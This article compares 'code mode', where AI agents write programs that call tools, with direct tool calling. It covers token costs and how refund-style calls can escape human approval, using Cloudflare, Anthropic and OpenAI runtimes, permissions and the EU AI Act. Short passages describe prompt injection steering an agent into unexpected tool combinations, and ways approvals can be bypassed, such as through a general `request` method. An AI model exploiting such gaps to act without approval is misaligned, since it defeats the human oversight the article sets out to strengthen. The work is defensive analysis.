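The score counts a completed task as 1 and a failed one as 0, and it also rewards using fewer tokens. Code mode raised Qwen's average score by 0.364, with about 0.222 coming from saved tokens and 0.135 from additional successes. Nemotron's average rose by 0.861, mostly from saved tokens. Gemma's rose by 0.118, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.011 to 0.244, so Rai could not rule out that code mode made no difference. Gemma's code mode runs were also erratic, and one took 890 seconds.

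Rai generated the 119 tasks from 21 templates, so they are less varied than 119 separately written tasks would be. The gains for Qwen and Nemotron remained significant in a second analysis that accounted for this.

Search accounts for some of the saving here too, but Rai's design separates its effect from that of programs. In another version of the test, a small model picked a few relevant tools in advance, and the agent called them directly. Qwen then used 15,099 tokens per task, with a success rate of 0.824. When it wrote programs using tools picked in the same way, it used 5,703 tokens per task, with a success rate of 0.983. Programs therefore helped Qwen even after the unnecessary definitions were removed. The difference was in the same direction for Gemma and Nemotron, but it was no longer significant once Rai allowed for the shared templates.

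The gap in tokens widened with more tools. When Rai gave Qwen ten tasks with 200 tools available, direct calling used 148,047 tokens per task, compared with 7,766 for code mode. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in the context window, so direct calling failed every time, while code mode completed nine of the ten tasks. This problem would only affect a host application that loads every definition at the start.

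The most useful finding for developers is that some models do much worse in code mode without a short description of what each tool returns. In the refund example, such a description would tell the model that a delivery record has a field called `arrivedOn`. Rai's interface included these descriptions, unlike Cloudflare's first one, and Rai repeated the test without them. Qwen's success rate barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.975. Gemma's fell from 0.891 to 0.664 and Nemotron's from 0.555 to 0.160, leaving both well below their results with direct calling.

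Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and improved them on practice tasks. MCP servers can declare the format of their results, but Rai did not test whether those declarations would work as well. Anthropic also advises developers to document the structure of a tool's output in detail. Studies that leave this information out may underestimate code mode. Without it, developers may be better off not using code mode, at least with weaker models.

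The company was synthetic, and its tools answered instantly. Real services take time to reply and sometimes fail, so Rai's results need to be replicated with real servers.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that do not

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested agents on 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark that uses live MCP servers such as Wikipedia, a unit converter and a weather service. They ran each task with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Three copies of GPT-4o scored the results.

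Code mode used fewer tokens, less time on average and fewer turns with every model. Direct calling often took dozens of turns, while code mode usually ran a program once or twice. The token savings grew when a task involved two or three servers. But code mode had more unusually slow runs, mostly because the agent spent a long time searching for tools.

The judges scored the quality of both methods about the same on most tasks. Code mode did worse on some tasks that involved three servers. In those cases, the model had usually made a wrong assumption when it planned the program, such as forgetting one of the conditions. An agent that calls tools directly can notice an odd result and change course at the next step. In code mode, the program runs to the end, and the model then has to write another one to correct the problem. Felendler and colleagues also found that code mode gives attackers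 more ways to interfere with an agent, partly because text from a tool can influence the code the agent writes next.

OpenAI has released several generations of models since the three in this study, and newer models may plan their programs better. Which tasks suit code mode probably depends less on the model. Code mode suits tasks where the model can state all the rules before it sees the data, such as arithmetic, unit conversion or running the same check on many items. It did less well on some Wikipedia and Reddit tasks, where an agent has to read what it finds and decide what is relevant.

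Anthropic gives developers similar advice on when to use programs. It recommends them for checks on many items, for large results that the program can filter or add up, and for searches that need many queries. It advises against them for a few calls with short answers, for work in which the model has to reason about each result before making the next call, and for tools that need immediate feedback from a user between calls.

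In the refund example, a small change to the request would remove most of the token savings. A program can identify a late delivery by comparing two dates, and it can do this 200 times without the model's help. If the employee had instead asked for refunds for customers with a reasonable complaint, a program could collect the complaints, but the model would have to read them. The program could still send the refunds once the model had chosen the customers.

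None of these comparisons measures whether a person could supervise the agent. Wang, Patel, Felendler, Rai and their colleagues scored their agents automatically, and nobody had to approve or refuse a call. They count fewer turns as an improvement, but with direct calling, each request also lets the host application show someone a call with its real values. The refund program would pass in Rai's simulated company as long as the right 37 customers got their money, even if no employee saw any of the refunds before they went out.

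## The case that code mode hides consequential calls

The shop's employee used to approve refund payments, but now approves a program that will make them, before any refund has an order number or an amount. The main objection to code mode is that this change matters whenever a call moves money, sends a message or deletes a record. Some of the clearest warnings come from companies that offer code mode, including OpenAI, Cloudflare and the German firm Dunkel Cloud.

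The employee, the model, the host application and the order system's server could each notice a wrong refund. Code mode doesn't affect them equally.

### What the employee approves

Suppose the host application shows the employee the whole program and asks once for permission to run it. The employee can see from the text that the program calls three tools, refunds only the orders that meet its condition, and pays back each order's full total. Under direct calling, the prompts would not contain this refund rule, because the model would apply it while reading the records.

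However, the employee can't tell from the text how many refunds to expect. The one call site for `refund_order` could issue no refunds, or one for every order the shop took in September.

*DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes the same limit more formally. DADL is a file format for describing a company's services to AI agents. Each file lists the available tools and the endpoint each one contacts. Dunkel states, as a property of the format, that anyone who has read the whole file knows every endpoint an agent could reach through it. But the file can't show which of those endpoints a program will contact or how many times, because that depends on the program's inputs and the data it finds.

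After the run, the employee learns only how many orders the program checked and how many it refunded.

### A fault in one expression

Suppose that 45 of the 200 orders have no delivery date, because the customers collected them from the shop. Another 37 arrived late, and the remaining 118 arrived on time. The original program chose the orders to refund with this condition:

```typescript
if (delivery.arrivedOn > order.promisedFor)
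```

The model could also have written it this way:

```typescript
if (!(delivery.arrivedOn <= order.promisedFor))
```

The first line selects orders that arrived after the promised date, and the second selects orders that did not arrive on or before it. These mean the same thing for any two valid dates. But when the delivery date is missing, JavaScript treats both comparisons as false. The first line then skips the order, while the exclamation mark in the second turns false into true, so the program pays a refund. With the second line, the program sends 82 refunds instead of 37. If each order cost 64.90 euros, the 45 mistaken refunds would total 2,920.50 euros.

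An employee who reads JavaScript could easily approve the second version, because it looks like a faithful translation of "refund everything that wasn't on time". The program would report that it had checked 200 orders and refunded 82, and someone who doesn't know how many orders were late would have no reason to doubt that number. Type checking would not help if the interface resembled Cloudflare's first one, which allowed a tool to return anything.

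Whether the program overpays also depends on how the delivery service records a missing date, which the program's text does not show:

| What the delivery record contains | Refunds with the first condition | Refunds with the second condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No date, or the value `null` | 37 | 82 |
| An empty piece of text | 37 | 37 |
| A placeholder such as "9999-12-31" | 82 | 82 |

With the placeholder, even the original program refunds 45 customers by mistake. An employee could check every line of it and find nothing wrong.

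Individual prompts would not make the mistake obvious either, because each would show only an order number and an amount. But the employee would see 82 real orders before paying, and might recognise some that customers had picked up at the counter.

### What the model can notice

In code mode, the model writes the condition before it has read any delivery records, unless it runs a trial program first. Under direct calling, it would read all 200 delivery results before requesting a refund. It might still misjudge the blank dates, but it would see them and could ask the employee what to do.

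The model also can't react to anything that happens partway through. Suppose the third refund comes back with a warning that the customer already received one last week. A model that requests refunds one at a time would read the warning and could stop. In code mode, the warning goes to the program, which continues to the fourth refund unless the model included a check for warnings. A model that calls tools directly but sends all its refund requests in one turn can't stop after the third refund either, but it has at least read the delivery records.

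With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the employee can't alert the model during the run. The program pauses at each call to one of the developer's tools and waits for the host application to return a result. The host's reply can contain only tool results. If the employee objects to the third refund, the host can return an error, but the error goes to the program, not the model.

The program may continue after a person refuses a call. In Cloudflare's guide *Build a single-tool Code Mode MCP server*, which explains how to put an existing server behind one `code` tool, errors from the original tools become exceptions that generated code can catch. A program written to skip failed refunds would treat a person's refusal like any other failure and continue with the remaining refunds.

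A model that never receives the delivery records can't detect that some are blank, though Anthropic presents the model's limited view as a privacy benefit.

The model could have the program print each order number, both dates and the amount. This uses more tokens, and the model reads the list only after the money has gone out. The list may also be incomplete. Cloudflare's wrapper cuts off a response at roughly 6,000 tokens, and its guide warns that this doesn't reduce the work the tools have already done. If a program made enough refunds, the last ones would reach customers without appearing in the model's context.

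### What the host application and the order system receive

The host application loses little information about the program's calls when they come back to it. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, a call to one of the developer's own tools arrives with the tool's name, its arguments and a `caller` field that identifies the program. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a numbered log that records the arguments of every call. A host could therefore show the employee all 82 refunds, at least afterwards. If it doesn't, the cause is the developer's interface rather than code mode.

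Before the program runs, however, the host has less to check. Dunkel points out that software can compare an ordinary MCP call with a fixed schema and approve it without running anything. The software has to analyse code to check a program in advance. Suppose the shop wants a person to review every refund above 1,000 euros. With direct calling, the host compares that limit with the amount in the request. In the program's text, the amount is `order.total`, so the host has no number to compare with the limit. Dunkel adds that existing approval prompts and monitoring tools show only the outer request to run the program, so developers must adapt them to show the calls inside it.

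*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents, draws a similar contrast. It calls structured tool calls easy to parse and auditable, and says free-form code handles loops and combinations of tools better but has fewer structural constraints. The framework also lets a model run code through a structured tool call. The outer call is then easy to parse, but its argument can be almost any program.

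The host loses much more when the sandbox runs on a server, as with Cloudflare's API server, because the individual refund calls never pass through the host.

The order system still receives every refund request with an order number and an amount, as it would under direct calling, only in quicker succession. Its developers could reject refunds for orders without a delivery date, or block an account that makes more than 50 refunds in an hour. Either rule would limit the damage from the faulty condition, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

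### One permission for every tool

According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), users of coding agents can set a separate permission for each tool. They can always allow it, approve each use or forbid it altogether. The data storage and analysis company Snowflake documents an example in *Permission modes*. By default, the agent asks before a tool call that could have side effects. The user can allow the call once, allow the tool for the rest of the session, or select "Always allow", which stops further prompts for that tool on that machine.

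With three separate tools, the shop's employee could choose "Always allow" for `list_orders` and `get_delivery` and keep the prompt for `refund_order`. If the order system offered a single `code` tool, "Always allow" would cover refunds as well as lookups, as with Cloudflare's `execute`. Keeping the prompts would mean approving every harmless lookup program too, and after a dozen of those the employee would be tempted to turn the prompts off.

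The claim that a user who pre-approves the `code` tool has pre-approved everything behind it is inferred from how these products work, not from a reported failure of a particular application. Its main premise is that software outside the system can no longer set permissions for individual tools. Dunkel confirms this for his own system, which replaces all tools with one for searching and one for running code. He notes that a developer could offer the tools separately again, but their definitions would then take up space in the context window. Offering only the dangerous tools separately would be a compromise that uses less space. For the shop, it would add only the definition of `refund_order`.

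A standing permission can also grow to cover more than it did when the user gave it. For many of the servers connected to its portals, Cloudflare updates the list of tools about every two hours, and new tools become available automatically unless an administrator has changed that setting. Suppose the order company adds a tool called `cancel_order`. An application that calls tools directly would receive the new name in its list and could ask the employee before using the tool, but one that already had permission to run code through the portal would receive no new name. Carey presents a similar feature of Cloudflare's API server as an advantage because agents can use new products through the same two tools.

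Administrators can still remove tools from a portal, and server developers can build checks into each tool. But Cloudflare warns that its wrapper does not provide lasting approvals for each call inside a program.

In Dunkel's system, whoever describes a tool can label it "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous". The system checks this label against the user's role at every call, so a "dangerous" tool is still checked when a saved program labelled "read" tries to call it. But the check depends on correct labels, and Dunkel doesn't settle what should happen if a label is wrong. All these checks also move the decision to allow a call from the employee to developers and administrators, who don't know what the employee asked for.

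Dunkel describes another risk, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. With direct calling, the attacker has to get the model to request a particular tool, and a host can block that tool by name. In code mode, the attacker could get the model to write a program that combines several tools in unexpected ways. The software still checks each call, but a list of permitted tool names kept outside the system now offers little protection.

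### From sandboxing to approval

Neither of the posts that introduced code mode in 2025 discusses human approval of individual calls. Varda and Pai concentrate on the sandbox, and the "supervisor" they mention is the software that holds the access keys. In a comment in one code sample, they note that developers can monitor or filter a program's internet traffic. Anthropic's post says that generated code needs a secure environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, but doesn't specify what to monitor.

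These measures stop a program from reaching things it was never given. The faulty refund program was given `refund_order` and makes 82 valid calls, so even a perfect sandbox would let all of them through.

OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026), recommends direct calling by default for writes (calls that change something) and for actions that need approval, to preserve "a clear authorization boundary". Developers decide for each tool whether the model can call it directly, from a program or both. If they don't specify, the model can only call it directly.

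In the guide's example, a program compares a company's stock of a product with demand for it. The sample instructions tell the model not to change anything from inside the program and to use direct calls for approval before any action that alters the inventory.

The shop could divide its task the same way. A program would call `list_orders` and `get_delivery` and print the late orders with their dates and totals. The model would read the 37 rows and request the refunds directly, so the employee could see every order number and amount before paying. The program would still make 201 of the 238 calls. If the model requested all the refunds in one turn, the task would need only one more turn than with code mode alone, although the model would have to write all 37 requests.

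This arrangement would also give the employee and the model a chance to catch the faulty condition, because the program would print 82 rows, 45 of them without a delivery date, before any money went out.

OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, and to require approval before high-impact actions, whether the model takes them directly or through a program. It doesn't claim that calls made by a program are invisible. Its guidance is therefore better evidence that approvals are easier to manage with direct calls than that code mode makes them impossible.

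Anthropic offers a similar setting for each tool, but describes it as guiding Claude towards one way of calling. A developer who wants to keep refunds out of programs would be wise to also have the host check the `caller` field and reject any refund called from a program.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires their designers to enable people to oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output and interrupting them with a stop button or a similar procedure.

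These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Neither article requires a person to approve each tool call. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the form of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

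The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that rejected job applicants in a loop probably would. If its log recorded only that a program had run, the employer would struggle to trace a particular rejection. A stop button would also help little if the program processed 200 applicants in 40 seconds. The agent's provider would have good reason to log each call and hold rejections for review, even though the Act doesn't prescribe either.

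### Shell scripts already bundle actions

Defenders of code mode can reply that programmers have worked this way for years. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* notes that some coding agents use little more than a shell, a program that runs typed commands. They use it to compile code, run tests and operate Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. A single shell command can already hide many actions. The command `rm *.log` deletes every file in the current folder with a name ending in ".log", but the person who approves it sees only the command, not how many files it will delete.

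The comparison shows that code mode didn't create the problem, but the problem may still be harmful. People who approve shell commands are often programmers, and many of the files they work on can be restored from Git, although a script can also delete a live database. With code mode in a company portal, employees who may not be able to read code give the same kind of approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds and emails.

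OpenAI, Cloudflare and Dunkel explain how a program could do harm without anyone seeing the individual calls, but not how likely that is. OpenAI and Cloudflare cite no accidents to support their advice, and Dunkel argues from the design of his own system.

Code mode also has one advantage over a shell. Carey points out that a shell gives attackers far more opportunities than an isolate does. A shell command can act on anything the user's account can reach, whereas every refund from a program in Cloudflare's isolate has to pass, by default, through software that could stop it.

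## The case that each call can still be stopped while the program runs

A sandboxed program can't pay a refund on its own. Each `refund_order` call has to leave the sandbox as a message to outside software, and by then it contains a real order number and amount. If that software belongs to the host application, the host can log the call, refuse it, or hold it while a person decides. Intercepting calls this way lets the employee judge each refund by its actual order and amount when the program requests it, instead of judging from the program's text beforehand.

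Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI all let developers intercept tool calls. They differ in how much of the work they leave to the developer and how long a program can wait for an answer.

### Cloudflare's abort and replay

Cloudflare's June 2026 announcement, *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery*, introduced a new runtime for code mode. The runtime, which is the software that manages a program from outside the sandbox, can stop the program at calls the developer has chosen.

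The developer writes a connector for each outside service. The connector holds the service's access key and offers the program a set of methods, such as `shop.list_orders` and `shop.refund_order`. To put refunds under a person's control, the developer adds one line to that method:

```typescript
refund_order: {
  description: "Refund an order.",
  requiresApproval: true,
  execute: async (input) => orderSystem.refund(input),
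}
```

Methods without this line run without a prompt. Cloudflare's setup guide *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* makes the same division for an agent that can list notes freely but needs approval to create one.

The runtime gives every call a number and records it in a log. Suppose the third order on the shop's list is the first that arrived late. When the program reaches that refund, the log would look roughly like this:

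| Number | Method | Arguments | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `list_orders` | September 2026 | Applied |
| 2 | `get_delivery` | Order 10480 | Applied |
| 3 | `get_delivery` | Order 10481 | Applied |
| 4 | `get_delivery` | Order 10482 | Applied |
| 5 | `refund_order` | Order 10482, 64.90 euros | Pending |

The runtime has completed the four "applied" calls and saved their results. It has not sent the refund to the order system, and it stops the program here without returning even a provisional result. The host application can then get the pending call from the runtime and show the employee the call's method and arguments. The model's one tool call returns the same details to the model.

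If the employee approves, the runtime starts the same code again from the first line in a new sandbox. When the program calls `list_orders`, the runtime returns the saved list instead of contacting the order system. It also returns the saved results of the three delivery checks. This time it sends the refund, saves the result, and lets the program move on to the fourth order. Cloudflare calls this "abort and replay" and each run of the code a "pass".

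Because the program starts over, nothing has to stay in memory while the employee decides. The log is in a database, so the program can wait through a lunch break even if Cloudflare unloads the agent. The model also doesn't have to write any code for pausing.

Replay works only if the program does the same thing each time. On every pass, call number 5 must use the same connector, method and arguments as before, or the runtime ends the program with an error. Suppose the model had written the program to add interest up to the current minute. The employee approves 64.93 euros, but when the program runs again it calculates 64.94. The runtime stops the program, so the order system never gets a request for an amount the employee hasn't seen. A program that needs the current time or a random number can avoid the error by using `codemode.step()`, which saves the value on the first pass.

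This check is the most useful part of the design for oversight, because it ties the call that runs to the call that the runtime held. But in Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, the application's command for approving a call identifies only the program's run, although the command for rejecting one includes the call's number. If the employee clicked "Approve" twice on a slow page, the second click could arrive after the program had paused at the next refund, and approve that refund unseen. A careful developer would have the application check that the pending call is still the one on the screen. The signed approvals in the AI SDK avoid this problem because each is valid for only one call.

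### What the employee sees with 37 approvals

If the shop requires approval only for `refund_order`, the employee answers 37 prompts and the code runs 38 times, once up to the first refund and once more after each approval. The 201 calls that only read records need no prompt, and each contacts the outside service only once because later runs use the saved results.

Cloudflare lists a default limit of 60 seconds for this sandbox, which is enough for the 40 seconds of delivery checks. A 30-second limit would have cut them off. The limit appears to apply to each pass separately, and no code runs while the employee decides.

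However, the employee can't tell from the first prompt how many refunds the program will make. The program checks each order just before refunding it, so nobody yet knows whether 36 more refunds will follow. The faulty condition would produce 82 prompts, and the employee might become suspicious only after approving several dozen of them.

The log could make the 45 mistaken refunds easier to spot, because each order's delivery record comes directly before its refund. An application could show that record next to the amount, and the employee would see that the arrival date was blank. The developer would have to add this display, since the pending call contains only the refund's arguments.

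If the employee refuses a refund, the runtime ends the program, but the refunds it has already paid stay paid. If the employee refuses the 20th of 37, for example, the first 19 customers have their money and the last 17 get nothing until someone starts a new program. That program begins with an empty log, so it has to leave out the first 19 orders or it will try to refund them again. A separate rollback command can reverse earlier calls, but only where the connector's developer has written code to undo them.

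The approval setting is also either on or off for a whole method, so the shop can't use it to refer only refunds above 1,000 euros to a person. The developer could work around this by writing two methods. One would run without approval but reject amounts above the limit, and the other would accept any amount but always require approval.

After the run, the application can look up all 37 refunds in the log, with their order numbers, amounts and results. If the program used a saved piece of code, which Cloudflare calls a snippet, the runtime adds the snippet's calls to the same log.

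### Ways the pause can fail

To save time, a model might write a program that sends all 200 delivery checks at once. The runtime numbers calls in the order they arrive, and that order can change between passes. If the check for order 10481 arrives before the one for order 10480 on the second pass, the arguments no longer match the log. The program then ends with an error before it reaches the refund the employee has just approved. Cloudflare therefore advises making calls one after another in any program that might pause, which gives up some of the speed that makes code mode attractive.

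Interception also fails if the program can reach a service another way. Cloudflare's sandbox blocks direct internet access by default, but a developer can allow it, and the runtime can't hold a request sent that way because it isn't a connector call. A less obvious gap is in the connectors that Cloudflare generates from a formal description of a service. Each has a method for every operation, plus a general method, `request`, that can send any request to the service. If the developer required approval for `refund_order` but not for `request`, a program could probably send the same refund through `request` without an approval prompt.

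The runtime marks a call as "executing" before it contacts the service and as "applied" after it saves the result. If the host application crashes between these two steps, nobody can tell from the log whether the customer got the money. The runtime won't resume such a run, so it doesn't risk paying twice, but someone has to check the order system.

The log is also temporary. By default, the runtime keeps the records of 50 finished programs and deletes older ones when a new program starts. The refund program counts as one record, however many passes it needs. If the shop's agent ran 51 lookup programs the next day, the runtime would delete the refund record when the 51st started. To avoid losing it, the developer could raise the limit or copy the record elsewhere beforehand.

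Each log entry shows whether the call required approval, but it has no field for who approved it or when. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to its approval systems, includes sample code that saves the approver, the decision, the time and the reason in a separate table. The sample is for Workflows, another Cloudflare product, but the shop would need something like it to find out later who had approved a refund.

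Cloudflare describes the code mode package as experimental and says future versions may break existing applications. In August 2026, Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* still told developers to "use caution in production". No independent researchers have published a test of how reliably the pauses work, so the evidence for them is Cloudflare's own documentation.

A newer package, Cloudflare Computer, removes some of these limits. According to Cloudflare, a function the developer writes can pause the program by calling `ctx.interrupt()`. The function already has the call's arguments, so it could ask a person only about refunds above 1,000 euros. Several calls can be pending together, and the program continues once each has an answer.

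Computer handles crashes differently. After an interruption, it runs the program again and may repeat a call whose result it had not saved, even if the action succeeded the first time. It could then issue the same refund twice, for example. Cloudflare's sample code guards against this by sending the service an identifier for each call, so the service can recognise a repeat. Developers can also mark an operation as unsafe to repeat.

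### Anthropic's four-minute limit

With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a Python program that Anthropic runs in a container on its own servers. The program pauses at every call to one of the developer's own tools, dangerous or not, and Anthropic's API sends the call to the host application, marked with the `caller` field. The application also receives the program's text, so it could show the employee a refund call together with the code that made it.

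The program waits for the result of each call, and the application can run any check before returning one. For example, it could pay small refunds immediately, show the employee those above 1,000 euros, and return an error for orders without a delivery date. A developer could apply the same rules to direct calls. There is no approval setting to switch on, so if the developer doesn't write any rules, the application runs each call as it arrives.

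However, if no result arrives within about four minutes, the call fails with a timeout error inside the program. Anthropic says Claude receives the error and typically tries the call again. The API's response also contains an expiry time for the container, but Anthropic warns developers not to treat that time as the deadline for returning a result, because it is later than the actual deadline.

Four minutes is enough for an employee who is watching the screen, but not if the shop needs approval from a manager who is in a meeting, or if the employee wants to phone the customer first.

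A late approval can also lead to a duplicate refund. Suppose the employee approves a refund after six minutes and the application then pays it. By then the program has stopped waiting, and Claude may have requested the same refund again. The application would need to discard late approvals or recognise that it has already refunded the order. It also has to keep a record of refunds made before the error, because Claude may write a new program that could start again from the top of the list.

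A program can send several calls at once, and the application then has to answer all of them in a single message. If the program sent all 37 refunds this way, the employee could review them as one list, which is easier than answering 37 separate prompts. But the employee would have about four minutes for the whole list.

The developer could avoid the deadline by having the application reply at once that each refund is "awaiting approval". The application would keep a list of the refunds and pay them after the employee approved them. The program would finish in seconds, but its last line would have to report the refunds as requested, since no money would have gone out yet.

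Anthropic also offers an MCP connector, which lets developers use MCP servers through its API, but programs can't call the tools it provides. A developer who wants a program to use an MCP server can connect the host application to that server and offer the server's tools as the application's own. The application would then receive each of those calls too.

### OpenAI's separate items

OpenAI's version also runs the program, which is in JavaScript, on the company's own servers. The API returns a list of items to the application. One item contains the program's text, another contains its final output, and each call to one of the developer's functions has its own item.

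In OpenAI's example of comparing stock with demand, the application receives one item containing the program and two containing its lookups. It runs both functions and returns the results. It must copy the `caller` field into each reply because OpenAI uses that field to resume the right program. A program can pause like this several times, so an application could ask the employee about each refund as it arrives.

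For tools from MCP servers, OpenAI provides a `require_approval` setting that can pause a running program until the application approves the call. Developers don't have to write this pause themselves, as they do for their own functions, but they still have to show the approval request to someone.

OpenAI's guide gives no deadline for the application's answer. The item with the program's text also holds data that OpenAI uses to resume or replay the program, and the feature doesn't need a container that stays alive between requests. This suggests that a program could wait longer than Anthropic's four minutes, but developers would have to test how long before relying on it. The guide also advises developers to make their functions safe to repeat where possible, in case a replay calls one twice.

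OpenAI still recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data, even though its programs can pause.

### One list instead of 37 prompts

The shop can also follow that advice and keep refunds out of the program, which then only returns a list of proposed refunds. In a strict version of this split design, a person approves the list and a second step pays exactly the refunds on it. The program for the first step could look like this in Cloudflare's runtime:

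```typescript
async () => {
  const orders = await shop.list_orders({ month: "2026-09" });
  const proposed = [];

  for (const order of orders) {
    const delivery = await shop.get_delivery({ orderId: order.id });

    if (delivery.arrivedOn > order.promisedFor) {
      proposed.push({
        orderId: order.id,
        amount: order.total,
        promisedFor: order.promisedFor,
        arrivedOn: delivery.arrivedOn,
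      });
    }
  }

  return proposed;
}
```

The developer gives this program access to `list_orders` and `get_delivery` but not to `refund_order`. It makes 201 calls and returns 37 rows. If the condition is wrong, the worst result is an incorrect list of orders.

The application then shows the employee all 37 rows before any money goes out. The employee can cross out one row and approve the other 36, whereas in Cloudflare's runtime, refusing one refund would end the program.

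In the second step, the developer's own code calls `refund_order` once for each row of the approved list. The model shouldn't copy the list, because it could leave out a row or mistype an amount. If the model has to start the second step, the developer can offer it a tool that takes the whole list as its argument. The AI SDK's signature would then protect the list from changes after approval.

A similar arrangement is possible inside one program. The shop's developer could replace `refund_order` with `refund_orders`, a method that takes a list and requires approval. The program would collect the late orders and call this method once at the end. Cloudflare's runtime would hold that call with all 37 rows in its arguments, so the employee would approve once and the code would run twice instead of 38 times. Replay would stop the program if the second pass produced a different list.

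The list can wait much longer than a paused program in Anthropic's version, because no program is running. Cloudflare suggests its Workflows product for approvals that may take months or years. Its sample code for expense claims waits up to seven days for an answer. Another sample schedules a reminder for four hours later and refers the claim to a manager after 24 hours.

A long wait is also risky because the records may change after the program has read them. Another employee might refund order 10482 by hand on Tuesday, before someone approves the list on Wednesday. The second step should check each order again and skip any already refunded. It shouldn't add new orders, even if more late deliveries have turned up, because nobody has approved those.

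OpenAI's guide supports a division like this. For tasks that use both programs and direct calls, it advises developers to define a single handoff between the two and avoid switching back and forth. But some tasks are harder to divide. If an agent has to open an account for a new customer and then place an order under the account number, that number doesn't exist until the account is opened. A list of proposed actions would have to leave the number blank, or the person would have to approve the task in two stages.

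### Calls that software receives and nobody reads

In all three products, software outside the sandbox can receive a refund call with its real values. This answers the claim that code mode makes such calls invisible. A person may still not see them, because the host application can record and run a call in a fraction of a second without displaying it.

OpenAI's sample code works this way. Its loop takes each function call from the response, runs the function and returns the result, with no step where a person could object. That is reasonable for the two harmless lookups in the example. But if a developer replaced them with `refund_order` and left the loop unchanged, the application would handle all 82 faulty refunds individually without anyone approving them.

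Cloudflare's log has the same limitation. It would contain all 238 calls of the original refund program, but the employee would see only the 37 that paused the program. Someone could read the 201 lookups later, if the developer had built a page to display them and the record still existed.

A prompt also helps only if the person reading it understands the arguments. An order number and an amount are usually clear. But Cloudflare also lets programs control a web browser through Chrome's debugging commands. If the shop's agent paid refunds through a website, the call that issued the refund might be a mouse click, with two coordinates as its arguments. The person would also need to see the page. Cloudflare offers a live view of the browser and optional recordings.

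If the order company runs the sandbox on its own server, the shop's application won't receive the refund calls by default. The order company could install Cloudflare's runtime there, hold each refund, and send the pending call back to the application. The employee could then answer as before, but only if both companies had built support for this exchange.

The table compares the three products when the developer's own application receives the calls.

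| | Cloudflare's runtime | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the application can see | Every connector call, with its number and arguments | Each call to the developer's tools, with its arguments and `caller` field | The program, its output and each call to the developer's functions, as separate items |
| Whether it can ask a person | Yes, with a setting for each method | Yes, if the developer writes the check | Yes, with a setting for MCP tools or a check that the developer writes for functions |
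| How long the program waits | Until someone answers or the application clears old runs, by default those over 24 hours old | About 4 minutes for each call | The guide gives no limit |
| What record remains | Calls, arguments and most results, for the last 50 finished programs by default | Whatever the application logs, plus container data that Anthropic keeps for up to 30 days | The response items, if the application saves them or has OpenAI store them |

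## The case for fixed limits in place of approval prompts

An approval prompt helps only if someone is there to answer it and reads the call before clicking "Approve". Some researchers and developers would rather decide beforehand what a program can do, so that fewer of its calls need watching. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, argue that confirmation prompts tire users, who then tend to ignore them. They also consider simple lists of permitted commands or folders too crude, because such lists take no account of context. They want limits that are strict enough to replace a reviewer but leave the agent room to work.

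### Bindings instead of network access

On most platforms, a program that needs a private service starts with general network access and sends the service a request along with a secret key. To restrict the program, a developer has to filter its traffic. Varda and Pai argue that this is hard both for the person writing the filter, who may struggle to identify which requests a service needs, and for the model, which has to guess which ones the filter will block.

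Cloudflare's bindings make the filter unnecessary because the sandbox has no network access or keys and can reach only the services for which the host application has added an object. If the shop's developer adds an object for the order system but none for email, the program cannot send email, even without a rule against it. The interface shows the model what it is allowed to call.

Computer scientists call such an object a capability, because a program can use a resource only if it holds the object. Odersky and colleagues trace the idea to operating systems such as Hydra.

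The host can also fix some settings when it creates a binding. The shop could use this to record which employee started the program. If the program passed the employee's name as an argument instead, the model could write any name there.

But a binding is only as narrow as the methods it offers. The faulty program has `refund_order` because the task requires it.

### Limits inside the tool

The developer can limit a tool by offering a read-only version, like the search method in Cloudflare's example of an agent with a knowledge base. Most questions about deliveries need only read access to the order system.

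When a tool has to change something, the developer can put the limits in its code. OpenAI's advice to check every call, whoever makes it, is easiest to follow there, because direct requests and generated programs then meet the same checks. The shop's refund method might look like this:

```typescript
refund_order: {
  description: "Refund an order.",
  execute: async (input) => {
    const order = await orderSystem.get(input.orderId);

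    if (input.amount > order.total) {
      throw new Error("The refund is larger than the order.");
    }
    if ((await countRefundsToday()) >= 50) {
      throw new Error("The shop has reached today's limit of 50 refunds.");
    }
    return orderSystem.refund(input);
  },
}
```

The first check limits the amount and the second limits the number. The developer could add a third that compares the amount with what this employee may approve.

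The faulty program, which treats a missing delivery date as a late delivery, attempts 82 refunds. The cap lets the first 50 through and stops the last 32. Since 45 of the 82 are mistakes, the damage depends on where those orders come in the list:

| Position of the 45 mistaken orders | Mistaken refunds paid | Correct refunds paid | Late customers left without a refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at the end | 13 | 37 | 0 |
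| Spread evenly | About 27 | About 23 | About 14 |
| All at the start | 45 | 5 | 32 |

The shop loses 64.90 euros on each mistaken refund, for a total of between 843.70 and 2,920.50 euros. In the worst case, the cap prevents none of the mistaken refunds and blocks 32 correct ones.

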